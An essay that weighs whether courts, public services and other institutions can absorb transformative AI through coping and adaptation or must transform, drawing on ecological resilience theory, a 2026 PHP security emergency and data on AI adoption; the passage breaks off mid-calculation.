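# Whether societies can absorb transformative AI or must transform around it

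## What transformative AI is and what resilience means

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence whose effects on society are comparable to those of the industrial revolution. Resilience is a system's capacity to absorb disturbance and reorganise while keeping essentially the same function, structure, identity and feedbacks. These definitions raise the question of whether courts, tax offices, schools and legislatures could absorb a change of that size and remain recognisably what they are, or whether people would have to replace them.

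In a country where AI systems do most office work, drafting a legal claim might take minutes instead of several days, and the number of claims filed in a civil court might triple. The court could hire temporary judges, clear the backlog and carry on as before. This is bouncing back, and the ability to do it is called coping capacity. The court could instead adapt by charging for claims filed in bulk and using software to sort the simple ones, while judges still decide cases and losing parties still appeal. Or the legislature could conclude that human judges cannot keep up, and transform the system by building a new one in which AI decides disputes and people only write the rules and audit the results. The boundary between adapting and transforming is harder to draw than this example suggests.

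An institution could also change without anyone deciding that it should. For example, judges might keep signing rulings while software drafts all of them, until after ten years few judges could write one unaided. It is unclear whether that court would have kept its function and identity.

### Rival definitions of transformative AI

Older terms such as "human-level AI" and "artificial general intelligence" define AI by comparison with a person. In *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019) prefer "transformative AI", which is defined by its effects, because AI could change society profoundly without matching human cognition. They collect four earlier definitions. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, defined it in 2016 as AI that brings about a transition at least as significant as the agricultural or industrial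 revolution. Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe used a similar comparison in 2019. Dafoe had earlier written of "radical changes in welfare, wealth or power". Michael Horowitz placed transformative AI between a system for one narrow task and a superintelligence.

Horowitz's definition differs from the others because it describes what a system can do, so a system could meet it without being used. The comparisons with the industrial revolution provide a reference point but don't specify what "comparable" means. Dafoe's wording is even vaguer, but it covers a case that might not show up in growth figures, in which AI mainly changes who holds power.

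Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone propose a graded scale. Every level requires practically irreversible change, meaning change that no group could undo even with the will, knowledge and resources to try. Electricity meets this requirement, because removing it now would disrupt healthcare and trade and probably kill a great many people. The levels differ in how much of life the change affects and how extreme it is.

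| Level | What the AI could bring about | Historical comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Narrowly transformative | Practically irreversible change, mainly in one domain such as warfare or education | Nuclear weapons |
| Transformative | Practically irreversible change in most important aspects of life | Electricity, the internal combustion engine |
| Radically transformative | Change of the same breadth that also radically shifts measures of human progress and well-being, or reverses trends that had seemed permanent | The agricultural and industrial revolutions |

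This section's opening definition matches the bottom row of the table, not the row labeled simply "transformative". This often causes confusion, because someone who calls AI "already transformative" may mean a change like the one electricity brought, or only a change in one industry.

Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone named two technical routes to the middle level: systems that learn to make decisions from large stores of recorded data, and language models that let people instruct machines in ordinary words. Developers have since made much progress on the second. In late 2026 language models write software, draft documents and work as agents that carry out a series of actions as well as answer questions. But capability alone does not determine where AI falls on the scale. A court can use an excellent drafting system for a year and then drop it. How far AI has already changed society depends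 on whether courts, firms and ministries could still manage without it, which depends as much on those institutions as on the software.

The scale also leaves open whether milder change must come before radical change. Steam power and the domestication of plants led to much wider change, while nuclear weapons did not, at least not directly. If radical change can arrive without milder stages, institutions will get little warning. AI may also spread faster than electricity did, because it runs on computers and networks that people already have.

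### How resilience moved from forests to societies

The economic historian Joel Mokyr has described the industrial revolution as a "phase transition", after which the economy no longer followed its old rules. Ecologists had already spent decades studying systems that stay stable for a long time and then change their behaviour.

*Resilience and Stability of Ecological Systems* (Holling, 1973) distinguished two properties that ecologists had tended to treat as one. Stability is the ability to return to an equilibrium after a temporary disturbance, and a system is more stable the faster it returns and the less it fluctuates. Resilience is the ability to absorb change and persist with the same relationships among the parts. A system can have much of one and little of the other. The spruce budworm, an insect of eastern Canadian forests, is rare for decades and then multiplies and kills most of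 the mature balsam fir. It had done so six times since the early 1700s. Between outbreaks the fir crowds out spruce and birch, and each outbreak gives those trees room again, so the forest persists as a mix of species because the insect's numbers are so unstable.

The fisheries of the North American Great Lakes were the opposite, stable but not very resilient. Conditions varied little and fish numbers had been fairly constant, but the stocks proved easy to destroy. Holling suspected that managing a fishery for the largest steady catch could make it both more stable and less resilient. The same caution applies to offices. A court that closes a thousand cases every month looks healthy, but we can't infer from that what would happen in a month with five thousand.

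*Resilience, Adaptability and Transformability in Social–ecological Systems* (Walker, Holling and colleagues, 2004) extended the idea to people together with the land and water they use, and is the source of the definition of resilience given at the start. It added the terms adaptability, the capacity of people in a system to influence its resilience, and transformability, the capacity to create a fundamentally new system when conditions make the existing one untenable. Both terms reflect that people, unlike trees, can sometimes see a change coming and act on purpose.

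Folke, Carpenter and colleagues (2010) then tied the terms more closely together in *Resilience Thinking*, treating adaptability as part of resilience and arguing that transformation on a small scale can support resilience on a larger one. For example, a country might replace its small-claims court with something quite new to keep the law accessible to everyone.

Development researchers turned these ideas into a practical scheme. *Resilience* (Béné, Godfrey Wood and colleagues, 2012), a paper on poverty and disasters, described three capacities. Absorptive capacity lets a household or community buffer a shock and persist unchanged. When a shock exceeds that capacity, people draw on adaptive capacity to make incremental adjustments, such as new farming methods or a second source of income. When adjustment is not enough, they need transformative capacity to change the basic structure of how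 they live. The researchers assumed that costs and risks rise from each response to the next, but said this still needed full investigation.

The same shock may require some people in a society to transform while others only need to absorb it. Béné and colleagues give the example of a drought in the Ethiopian highlands, which may force a farming family to change how it lives while a civil servant in the same community only cuts back for a season. The capacities also support one another, because people need the savings and institutions they build in stable periods to adapt or transform later. A court that spends all its staff time on this month's backlog has nobody left to redesign its procedures.

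Béné and colleagues treat transformation as part of resilience, so a society that replaced all its institutions and prospered could count as resilient. Walker and colleagues distinguish resilience and adaptability, which concern a particular system, from transformability, which concerns replacing it. The narrower usage is better suited to the question about AI, because if resilience includes every successful response, knowing that institutions are resilient doesn't tell us whether they survive.

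### Basins, thresholds and feedbacks in a lake

Shallow lakes show how a system can pass from one pattern to another. Some are clear, with plants growing on the bottom, while others are turbid, full of algae and stirred-up mud. Ecologists describe a lake's condition at a given moment by its state variables, such as the phosphorus in the water, the phosphorus in the sediment and the area covered by plants. A basin of attraction is the range of conditions from which the lake tends to return to the same pattern. The edge between two basins is a threshold. It is also a tipping point if the lake's own feedbacks carry it the rest of the way to the other pattern once it has crossed.

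Carpenter, Walker and colleagues (2001) describe one such feedback in *From Metaphor to Measurement*. Phosphorus feeds algae. When the water holds little of it, few algae grow, oxygen stays plentiful through the summer, and phosphorus stays bound to iron in the sediment. When the water holds a lot, algae bloom, die and sink, and their decay uses up the oxygen near the bottom. Without oxygen, the iron releases its phosphorus, which feeds more algae. Each state therefore helps to maintain itself.

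This makes it possible to put a number on resilience, at least in a model. Phosphorus in the sediment changes slowly, so one can hold it fixed and ask where the faster-changing phosphorus in the water will settle. If the sediment holds little, the lake returns to clear water after any pulse of pollution, and the resilience of the clear state is infinite. If the sediment holds a great deal, the lake always turns turbid, and the resilience of the clear state is zero. In between, both states are possible, and an unstable balance point separates them:

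resilience of the clear state = P(unstable) − P(clear)

Here P(clear) is the phosphorus level in the water at which a clear lake settles, and P(unstable) is the level above which the lake goes on to become turbid. Suppose, with invented figures, that these are 0.03 and 0.08 milligrams per litre. The lake recovers from a storm that washes in 0.04 but turns turbid after one that washes in 0.06. As phosphorus builds up in the sediment, the gap between the two levels narrows, and eventually the smaller storm is enough to turn the lake turbid. The water can look much the same as the gap narrows, although a lake near the threshold may recover more slowly from small disturbances.

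The final push can therefore be slight. Holling cites a small crater lake in Italy that stayed unproductive while the land around it changed from steppe to grassland to forest. Then, around 171 BC, the Romans built the Via Cassia, a road that subtly altered the flow of water, and the lake's whole biology changed soon after.

Restoring a system to a state it has lost can be harder than keeping it there. Ibelings, Portielje and colleagues (2007), in *Resilience of Alternative Stable States during the Recovery of Shallow Lakes*, analysed about three decades of data from Lake Veluwe in the Netherlands. The lake lost its clear, plant-filled state in the late 1960s, when phosphorus was above 0.20 milligrams per litre, and regained it only after phosphorus had fallen below 0.10. Ecologists call this gap between the two levels hysteresis.

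Recovery was also slow. The authorities cut the phosphorus entering the lake by about two thirds in 1979, and algae declined promptly, but the water stayed murky because wind and bottom-feeding bream kept stirring up mud that no plants held down. Clear water returned to the whole lake only around 1996, after plants had recolonised the shallows and commercial fishing had removed most of the bream. In this lake, mud and fish therefore hindered recovery more than phosphorus leaking from the sediment did. Ibelings and colleagues add that field data alone could not formally prove cause and effect.

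The lake picture does not seem to generalise well, even within freshwater ecology. Capon and colleagues (2015) reviewed 135 papers whose titles and keywords suggested sudden change, a sample biased towards finding it, and found little evidence of alternative stable states outside some shallow temperate lakes. Folke and colleagues themselves call clear-cut basins a highly simplified image of real ecosystems. The lake is best treated as an illustration of a mechanism, not as a reason to expect that mechanism everywhere. A claim that a court or parliament has a tipping point needs separate evidence of a feedback that would push it past that point.

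### Four aspects of resilience, applied to a court

Walker and colleagues divide resilience into four aspects. Latitude is how far a system can change before it loses the ability to recover. For a court system, it is how large the backlog, or the share of rulings drafted by software, could grow before judges could no longer go back to deciding cases themselves. Resistance is how hard the system is to change. A court's resistance comes from things like secure tenure for judges and a procedural code that only the legislature can amend. Precariousness is how close the system already is to a threshold. A court where only two elderly clerks can check the software's work is closer than one where forty clerks can. Panarchy is influence from larger and smaller scales, as when a finance ministry cuts the court's budget or law firms stop training junior lawyers.

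These aspects interact, and Walker and colleagues advise against measuring them separately. For example, healthy human body temperature is very precarious because it lies close to the lethal limit, but natural selection has produced strong controls that keep the body from crossing it. Managed fisheries and modern farmland have no such long history of selection, and they collapse more often. Courts have had centuries to develop appeals, published reasons and rules against bias. Those safeguards developed in response to the failings of human judges, and there is no particular reason to expect them to work against the failings of software that a court adopted three years ago.

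### Resilience of what, to what?

The claim that a court or a country is "resilient" can be checked only if it names the arrangement that is supposed to last and the disturbance it is supposed to withstand, which Carpenter and colleagues summarise as resilience "of what, to what". The time span matters too. Iron axes helped early farming societies persist by letting them clear more forest and grow more food. But once too little forest remained, leaving fields fallow no longer restored the soil, so the early gain led to a later loss. Similarly, a court that hands drafting to AI may become more resilient to a surge of claims this year but less resilient in a decade to a software error that its judges can no longer recognise.

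Some parts of a society can adapt to a change that transforms others, so a single answer for "society" as a whole can hide opposite answers for its parts. Walker and colleagues list the industrial revolution among their examples of transformation, and transformative AI is by definition a change on that scale. When Britain industrialised, its economy became a different system, while its Parliament, juries and common law survived with heavy reforms. Change on that scale therefore doesn't require every part of a society to transform.

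Resilience is also not always desirable. A turbid lake is resilient, and Carpenter and colleagues point out that dictatorships can be too. Surveillance deters people from organising, and the lack of organised opposition leaves the surveillance unchallenged. Cheap AI surveillance could strengthen this feedback, which works like the one that keeps a lake full of algae. Folke and colleagues regard the resilience of behaviour patterns in society as a serious obstacle to protecting the climate. In such cases, the sensible aim is to weaken the resilience of the existing arrangement.

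Béné and colleagues found that almost none of the dozens of definitions of resilience they reviewed mention power or people's freedom to choose. They describe a family that loses an income and moves to a cheaper, more dangerous part of town. The move helps the family cope with the loss but leaves it living in worse conditions. A community can likewise become more resilient in ways that harm some of its members, most often those who were already badly off. If the imagined court survives its flood of claims by charging new fees that some people cannot afford, its function and structure may be intact, but the people it turned away would have good reason to doubt that it is still the same court.

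## Absorbing a shock and recovering from it

A court that hires temporary judges to clear a backlog and then lets them go has bounced back, because it is roughly what it was before. One measure of the ability to bounce back is engineering resilience, or how quickly a system returns to normal after a disturbance. Holling called this stability in 1973. The other is ecological resilience, or how large a disturbance a system can survive and still return to normal. Walker and colleagues warn against treating speed of return as the measure of resilience, because it misses some of the ways a system with several stable states can fail.

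### What a recovery costs

Suppose a city's online service for benefit claims normally handles 1,000 claims a day. A fault cuts it to 400, or 40% of normal, and repairs bring it back in a straight line over ten days. On a graph, the lost service is a triangle ten days wide and 60% high:

lost service = ½ × (100% − 40%) × 10 days = 3 days

The fault therefore causes the same loss as a complete three-day shutdown, or 3,000 claims. A fall to 80% with a recovery over thirty days would cause the same loss, though claimants might well prefer it to losing the service entirely just before the rent is due.

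A system that has returned to its old speed after a shock still needs spare capacity to catch up. If staff can handle only the usual 1,000 claims a day, they never clear the backlog of 3,000. If they can handle 1,100, they clear it thirty days after the service returns to normal.

### Why a fast return can hide a nearby threshold

The size of that triangle tells us nothing about how close the service came to failing for good. Suppose that claimants who get no answer start phoning and resubmitting their forms, which takes up the time of the staff who would otherwise fix the problem. Beyond some point, the shortfall feeds itself. A simple equation describes this, where x is the shortfall in percentage points:

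dx/dt = −r · x · (1 − x/a)

Here r is the rate at which a small shortfall closes, and a is the threshold above which a shortfall grows instead of shrinking. The two numbers are independent, so an office can have a high r and a low a. The figures below are invented.

| | Office A | Office B |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery rate, r | 1 per day | 0.2 per day |
| Threshold, a | 20 points | 70 points |
| Time to halve a 10-point shortfall | About 1 day | About 4 days |
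| After a 60-point shortfall | Keeps getting worse | Recovers |

Anyone who had only seen these offices deal with small faults would prefer Office A. The threshold can also move while daily performance stays the same, just as a lake can stay clear while phosphorus slowly builds up in its sediment. If Office A's experienced staff retire one by one, the two who remain may still fix minor faults within a day, but the largest fault the office could survive gets smaller every year.

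### The PHP flaws of October 2026

A recent emergency tests these ideas. PHP is the programming language behind nearly 70% of websites, including those that run on WordPress and Drupal. Krebs (2026) reported in *Widespread PHP Flaw May Cause Many Site Outages Today* that PHP's developers released emergency fixes on 21 October 2026 for two flaws that could let an attacker take full control of a web server. Security researchers called the pair PHP2Shell.

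A developer paid by the PHP Foundation had noticed part of the problem two years earlier, in 2024, while fixing something that outside auditors had reported. The Foundation explains in *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) that if a request for a page hit PHP's memory limit at exactly the wrong moment, PHP could leave half-finished data behind and later treat it as valid. Nobody could find a way to use this in an attack. The security team drafted several fixes, but each had drawbacks, and because the team decided by consensus, the work stalled and restarted for months. The Foundation calls the delay "a structural failure".

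AI-assisted audits added proof that the flaw was dangerous. On 11 August 2026, a researcher at the security firm Calif reported a way to use it to run code on a server, and OpenAI independently reported the same root cause that day. The security firm Wiz reported another method of attack on 24 August. According to Wiz, turning the flaw into an attack took a chain of steps "at the edge of what human researchers could practically achieve", and AI models made this much easier. Mihail Kirov, one of the 2024 auditors, makes a similar point in Tolmo's *We can now find flaws faster than anyone can fix them*, writing that the code was unchanged after two years but had become easier to examine. Tolmo sells security software, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but the Foundation's dates are consistent with it.

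The group that knew about the flaws kept them secret for about ten weeks. The fix required changes to about 200 files, according to *PHP2Shell* (Pearlman, 2026). On 20 October, two days before the planned release, the flaws' catalogue numbers began circulating online. Calif mistakenly published a video of its working attack. The next morning the software supplier Chainguard published packages that already contained the fix, and a capable attacker could have studied the fix to identify the flaws. PHP's developers brought the release forward to 13:40 UTC that day.

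Many organisations had already closed their sites as a precaution. McElroy (2026) reported in *UK orders dozens of official websites offline after flaw warnings* that the UK government had ordered dozens of official websites offline, and that the BBC and local councils had also hurried to protect their services. The Taiwanese IT firm Alion (2026), in *PHP2Shell漏洞衝擊*, listed the Finnish government, Edinburgh's council and the Dutch national cyber security centre among those whose sites went down. The Wikimedia Foundation took several systems offline, and some readers could not reach parts of Wikipedia for a time. Its status page marked the emergency maintenance complete at 00:30 UTC on 22 October, according to EconoTimes' *Wikipedia Outage Reports Top 3,000 During Wikimedia Security Work* (2026). That was about eleven hours after the fixes came out.

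The extent of the attacks is less clear. Amazon recorded an attempt four days before the fixes, according to InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026). That was also before the leak, so either information had escaped earlier than the developers realised or someone else had found the flaw. Attempts surged after details leaked, but on 23 October *The AI-Discovered Bug That Could Have Become a Cybersecurity Disaster* (Booth, 2026) still treated the disaster as one that had not happened. On 4 November *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (Ferreira, 2026) described an attack that "ravages servers". If both accounts are right, the damage grew after Wikimedia had finished its emergency maintenance, and the danger continued after service returned.

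### Spare capacity, and whose resilience the flaws tested

The recovery depended on capacity that people had set aside beforehand. In May 2026 the PHP Foundation (2026) announced a grant for extra security work, and it hired two more people to do it in July and September. Several of its staff could then work on the fix full time, and eventually around the clock. The network company Cloudflare began filtering attack traffic at 03:02 UTC on 21 October, more than ten hours before the fixes, which protected its customers in the meantime. Public bodies could close their websites because most of what people do there can wait a day.

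This capacity was very limited in places. Daubois's *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports* (2026) describes a small group of volunteers and contractors with little time. A volunteer, Ondřej Surý, prepared installable packages of the fixed versions, according to EconoTimes' *PHP's Emergency Fixes Highlight Reliance on Limited Security Staff* (2026). Many operators spent the day finding out whether they ran PHP at all. Spare capacity is also of little use if nobody has tried it recently. Wikimedia, for example, keeps its backup in working order by regularly moving all its wikis from one data centre to another as a drill. Wikimedia's *Wikis read-only* (2026) announced the next drill a few hours after the emergency maintenance ended, though the drill was not part of the response to the PHP flaws.

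In December, Irei (2026) asked in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the industry had overreacted. Even if little damage followed, that would not settle the question, because the shutdowns may be part of the reason. The shutdowns should be judged by what operators could have known at the time. If a council expects a takeover of its site to interrupt service for thirty days, closing the site for one day is worthwhile whenever it lowers the chance of a takeover by more than one in thirty. A working attack was already public, so it was not unreasonable to expect a reduction that large.

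For most people, the event meant a day without some websites. Technicians found the flaws, wrote the fixes, filtered the traffic and restarted the servers. Officials faced one hard decision, whether to cut the public off from services that still worked, and Baroness Lloyd had to defend it in the House of Lords. But no legislature had to change a law, and nobody had to learn a new trade. The episode is therefore good evidence about the people who maintain the web, but only weak evidence about society as a whole. A month without official websites would have been a much better test, because it would have shown whether benefit offices could still take claims on paper.

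### AI as a continuing pressure

A more basic problem with applying this concept to AI is that recovery presupposes an event that ends. After a flood the water goes down, and a town can rebuild what stood there before. AI systems keep improving and spreading, so there may be no earlier state to return to. On this view, AI resembles the car, which permanently changed how people live.

The aftermath of the PHP flaws supports this objection. The websites returned, but without the conditions that had kept them safe, because old code is still easy to search for flaws. *PHP Readies Critical Security Updates to Patch Another RCE Flaw* (Arghire, 2026) reports that someone disclosed another PHP flaw that let attackers run code two days after the fixes came out, and that the developers were still preparing its fix in mid-November. Between July and the October emergency, the PHP security team published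 15 flaws and worked through more than 100 reports that were invalid, duplicates or impossible to reproduce.

*Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI* comes close to the same position. It treats adaptation as "a continuous process" and divides it into avoiding harmful uses, defending against them, and remedying the damage afterwards. For AI-written scam emails, laws might deter some senders, better filters would stop some messages, and insurance could repay some victims. Only insurance resembles recovery, and even victims who get their money back will keep receiving convincing scams. The essay also notes that road deaths began to fall around 1970 while the number of vehicles kept growing. Societies achieved this through seatbelts, speed limits and new attitudes to drink-driving, rather than by returning to roads without cars.

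However, continuing change still arrives partly as separate shocks. AI tools for finding flaws have spread gradually, but the PHP leak began on a Tuesday afternoon, and Wikimedia had finished its emergency maintenance by early Thursday. Whether such shocks stay separate depends on how often they come. The benefits service in the earlier example regains 6 percentage points a day after losing 60. If a second fault of the same size comes ten days later, the service is back at 100% and can absorb it. If the second fault comes after only five days, the service has climbed to 70% and drops to 10%. A third, five days after that, stops it altogether. To keep recovering fully, a service must meet this condition:

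repair per day × days between shocks ≥ size of each shock

So shocks and pressures differ partly in degree. AI could turn shocks into a pressure by making them more frequent, or prevent this by speeding up repair. So far it seems to have helped more with finding flaws than with fixing them. The PHP team uses AI to check and group reports, but a person still makes every decision and works on every patch.

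The other reply is that coping gives a society time for slower work, such as replacing cryptography that AI threatens. That work is possible only if services survive in the meantime, so the Societal Capacity Assessment Framework, a proposed way to measure how well a country could handle AI, includes indicators of coping. Gaining time is a good reason to invest in recovery, but only if somebody uses it. PHP's developers did not agree on a fix for the memory flaw in the two years between its first signs and the first working attack.

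### When repeated recovery hides a decline

A system can also recover many times and still decline. If each recovery stops at 98% of the previous level, which most managers would report as complete, the system will be at about 82% of its original level after ten recoveries. Managers would see this loss if they compared each recovery with the original level rather than the previous one.

In other cases the service returns to its full level, but only by using up something that nobody replaces, such as savings, goodwill or the patience of a few experts. Engineers who work through weekends to handle each emergency may resign after the fourth, even though the record up to then shows four fast recoveries.

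Successful recovery can make the next shock worse. Walker and colleagues describe a common pattern in which a system ties up more of its resources in existing arrangements and becomes less able to respond to outside shocks. Their examples of systems that could not change until it was too late include flood control and forest fire suppression. Putting out every small fire protects the forest this year, but dead wood builds up and feeds a larger fire later. Similarly, a software team that patches each flaw in an old program may keep it in use while more programs come to depend on it.

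Recovery can delay change even when people calculate sensibly. Suppose each failure of an old system interrupts service for three days, and replacing the system would interrupt it for twenty. After any single failure, repair is much less disruptive than replacement. But after seven failures, 21 days of service have been lost and the old system is still there. Managers who expect further failures from the same cause should therefore compare the days lost to replacement with the days lost to all future repairs, not just the next one.

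## Adapting while keeping the same institutions

Adapting means changing an institution's rules, defences and habits while keeping the institution, as the court did when it started charging for claims filed in bulk. Adapting suits a pressure that never ends, so it is the obvious response to AI. Whether it is enough depends on how fast AI changes the conditions that courts, hospitals and ministries face, and how fast those institutions can change.

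### From an AI capability to a harm

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) defines adaptation as reducing the expected harm from AI while taking as given which capabilities exist and how far they have spread. The paper compares this approach to climate policy, in which countries can cut emissions or prepare for the warming that happens anyway.

They doubt that society can rely only on controlling the AI itself. In 2020, training OpenAI's language model GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in computing. Two years later, the company Mosaic claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that. As costs fall, more people can build a given capability, and some of them will leave out the safeguards. Anyone who has a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, can also remove its safeguards cheaply. Restrictions also block good uses along with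 bad ones. For example, a model that refuses to discuss viruses is less useful to a medical student.

In this account, harm from AI passes through five steps, and people can intervene before each one. The table follows one of the paper's examples, election manipulation.

| Step | What happens | In the election example | How people can intervene beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Development | Someone builds a capability | A company trains a model that makes realistic video | Leave the capability out, or train the model to refuse some requests |
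| Diffusion | Other people gain access to it | Anyone can make such videos cheaply | Release the model in stages, or only through a service the company controls |
| Use | Someone uses it in a way that could cause harm | A group fakes a video of a candidate | Avoid: make election interference a crime, and have social media check that account holders are human |
| Initial harm | The first harmful event occurs | Voters come to believe something false | Defend: teach the public about fakes, record where genuine footage came from, detect AI content |
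| Impact | Further damage follows | The result departs from what voters want, and trust in elections falls | Remedy: investigate openly and, in extreme cases, rerun the election |

Only the last three rows count as adaptation. Suppose a group plans to spread a fake video of a candidate confessing to a crime a week before the vote. The threat of prison may deter them, and checks on new accounts make the video harder to spread. If they go ahead anyway, voters have more reason to doubt the video when genuine news footage carries a record of its origin and the video doesn't. If many voters still believe it, an open investigation can establish what happened. Germany, India, Malawi and Serbia have all rerun elections, though not because of AI.

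The electoral commission, the courts and the press all survive in this example, with some new duties. However, the remedies depend on public trust, which the fakes damage. Once people know that convincing fakes exist, a politician can claim that a genuine recording is fake, and the losing side can dismiss the investigation.

Bernardi and colleagues offer the chain as a way to find options and make no claim about how well any particular option works. The chain also fits some harms better than others. In another of their examples, companies and governments hand more and more decisions to AI because it seems to do better than people, without anyone intending harm. Regulators could require audits or human approval, but they may be delegating their own decisions to AI too.

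### Noticing, deciding and acting in time

Someone has to choose among these options and carry them out. Bernardi and colleagues describe a three-step cycle in which people identify and assess a risk, find and compare possible responses, then put some into practice and measure the effect. The paper calls a society's capacity to keep this cycle going "resilience", but "adaptive capacity" is a clearer name for the ability of people and institutions to notice a change, decide on a response and carry it out in time.

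Information for the first step can come from several stages of a model's development and use. Before training a model, developers can report how much computing power they plan to use. Before its release, testers can look for dangerous capabilities. After release, usage figures and incident reports show where harm is occurring. Each later source is more reliable than a forecast but leaves less time to act.

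Knowing about a risk doesn't ensure that anyone acts. Governments took decades to act against smoking after its dangers were widely understood, and PHP's developers went two years without agreeing on a fix for a memory flaw in the language. According to Bernardi and colleagues, a response can also fail because the people involved understand the problem differently, because organisations lack money or skill, or because countries don't coordinate. The researchers worry about harms that become permanent if nobody stops them early, such as unrest after sudden labour market disruption.

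The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence by an international group of experts, also treats resilience as necessary. *Second International AI Safety Report 2026 warns of expanding capabilities*, a summary by the civil society project CADE, says the report concludes in favor of combining layered technical safeguards with better detection tools and stronger institutions. heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026* adds strengthening critical infrastructure. The review also found that pre-release tests don't always predict how a model behaves in the real world, and that developers often withhold key information. Both problems weaken the first step of the cycle, because the people who would have to adapt learn of a risk late.

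Governments nevertheless spend little effort on this work. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, suggest a political reason. Protecting schools, hospitals, power grids and small agencies requires a legislature to provide money and many bodies to cooperate. In the United States, decades of added procedure have slowed this cooperation. Restricting a few AI companies is much simpler because the president can often do it alone, and it feels fair to burden the firms that created the risk. Private firms also have little incentive to do this work, since a company that pays for public training or open data shares the benefit with everyone else.

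### The case that adaptation is enough

The best-known argument for relying on adaptation is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They compare AI to electricity, and Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, describes it as transformative "on the scale of the industrial revolution". But they expect the effects to unfold over decades, which would give institutions time to adjust.

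The argument distinguishes four processes that people often treat as one. Invention produces new methods, such as language models. Innovation turns methods into products. Adoption is a person's or firm's decision to use a product, and diffusion is the wider spread of its use, sometimes with changes to laws and customs. Each process has its own limit on how fast it can happen, so a sudden advance in methods need not cause a sudden change in society.

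Electricity is their main historical example. For nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, electric power had little visible effect on productivity. Factory owners gained little from electrifying existing plants. The gains came when they redesigned whole factories around production lines, which also meant changing how they hired, trained and supervised workers. They had to learn how to do this by experiment, industry by industry.

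Safety concerns slow diffusion further. The medical software company Epic sold a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, which performed well in the company's own tests. In hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing its predictions partly relied on conclusions doctors had already reached. A hospital that tests such a tool before relying on it slows diffusion for a good reason. On this view, institutions give themselves much of the time they need to adapt, because AI changes a hospital only as fast as the hospital adopts it.

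That reasoning does not cover deliberate attacks because, as Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge, an attacker can use a new capability without waiting for any organisation to adopt it. They rely instead on defenders having the same tools. Fuzzers, programs that feed software huge numbers of unusual inputs, have for years found flaws at a scale no person could match. Defenders had fuzzers too, often with better access to the code, and software became safer as a result. But Kapoor and Narayanan concede that attackers had a large advantage in the early years of the internet, and that AI might give them one again.

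Their later writing also limits the claim. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) accepts that the whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI systems come to improve themselves repeatedly with little human help. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan wrote in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026) that adapting will require "dramatic institutional change". They see existing institutions as a source of stability that still needs serious reform.

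The strongest case for adaptation is weaker than its title suggests, because it allows for very large changes. Electrification changed almost everything about how factory work was organised, which looks like transformation, but companies, wages and property law carried on. If AI follows the same pattern, national institutions could adapt while many of the offices inside them change beyond recognition.

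### How far AI had spread by late 2026

Recent figures for the United States mostly support the claim that diffusion is slow. The Census Bureau asks businesses whether they have used AI in the previous two weeks. *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026) reports that 3.7% had used it to produce goods or services in September 2023, and about 10% had by late 2025. The bureau then widened the question to cover any business function, and the figure jumped to about 18%. *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026) puts the latest figure at 25.0%. Adoption on the wider question therefore grew by about seven percentage points in roughly a year.

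*How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (Kemp, 2026) reports that 16% of US employees used AI at work every day in the third quarter of 2026, and 53% used it at least a few times a year. *Polls show how AI is changing the workplace* (Chalfant, 2026) puts weekly use at 28%. Frequent users told Gallup that they spend less time searching and writing, but most reported no change in how they work with colleagues. This is consistent with the early years of electrification, when factories installed electric motors but kept their old layouts.

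The gains are also concentrated. *AI and Time at Work* (Lazer, Uslu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 38,375 adults, found that 55% of workers use AI less than once a month, while the 9% who say it saves them eight or more hours a week account for more than half of all hours saved. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, only 37% of companies reported any effect of AI on operating profit, and that share had not grown. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), a Federal Reserve staff paper, also finds only small effects so far on productivity and employment.

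Capabilities have grown much faster than this. Carollo and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms alone make models three times more efficient each year, which would make them 27 times more efficient after three years. Their examples of AI speeding up research include what they call the "apparent resolution" of the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics. As a result, AI can do a growing number of things that most organisations don't yet use it for. Adoption may not stay slow, since a new product or a change in the law could bring many of these uses into practice at once.

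Researchers and commentators also disagree about why adoption is slow. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argues that the cause is not economic friction but AI's lack of abilities that ordinary jobs demand every day, such as judgement and learning on the job. If he is right, adoption could speed up quickly once AI gains those abilities, and institutions would have less time to adapt than Narayanan and Kapoor expect.

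The adoption figures don't settle whether AI's capability or institutional friction limits how fast it spreads. More than 60% of computing and publishing firms use AI, and overall adoption is 2.3 percentage points higher than firms predicted six months earlier. Patel could say that AI spreads fast where it is most capable, such as in writing software, while Narayanan and Kapoor could point to software firms' more skilled users and fewer safety rules. A clearer test would be a sector with strict rules and old procedures, such as medicine, once AI had plainly become good enough for most of the work. If adoption there still took decades, that would be strong evidence for friction.

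National averages of AI use can also mislead an institution about the workload it faces. A court's workload depends on who files claims, so if a few law firms use AI for everything and file thousands of claims a week, the court has a problem even in a country where most people rarely use AI.

### When speed alone causes failure

An institution can cope with every level of a change and still fail because the change comes too fast. Suppose we could score how much a court's rules, staff and software would have to change to deal properly with the AI that people around it use. Call this the gap. Each year the court closes 20% of the gap, and each year new uses of AI add 5 units:

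next year's gap = 0.8 × this year's gap + 5

A court that starts with no gap is 5 units behind after one year, 9 after two and 12.2 after three. The growth slows because 20% of a larger gap is a larger amount. It stops when the court closes exactly as much as AI adds:

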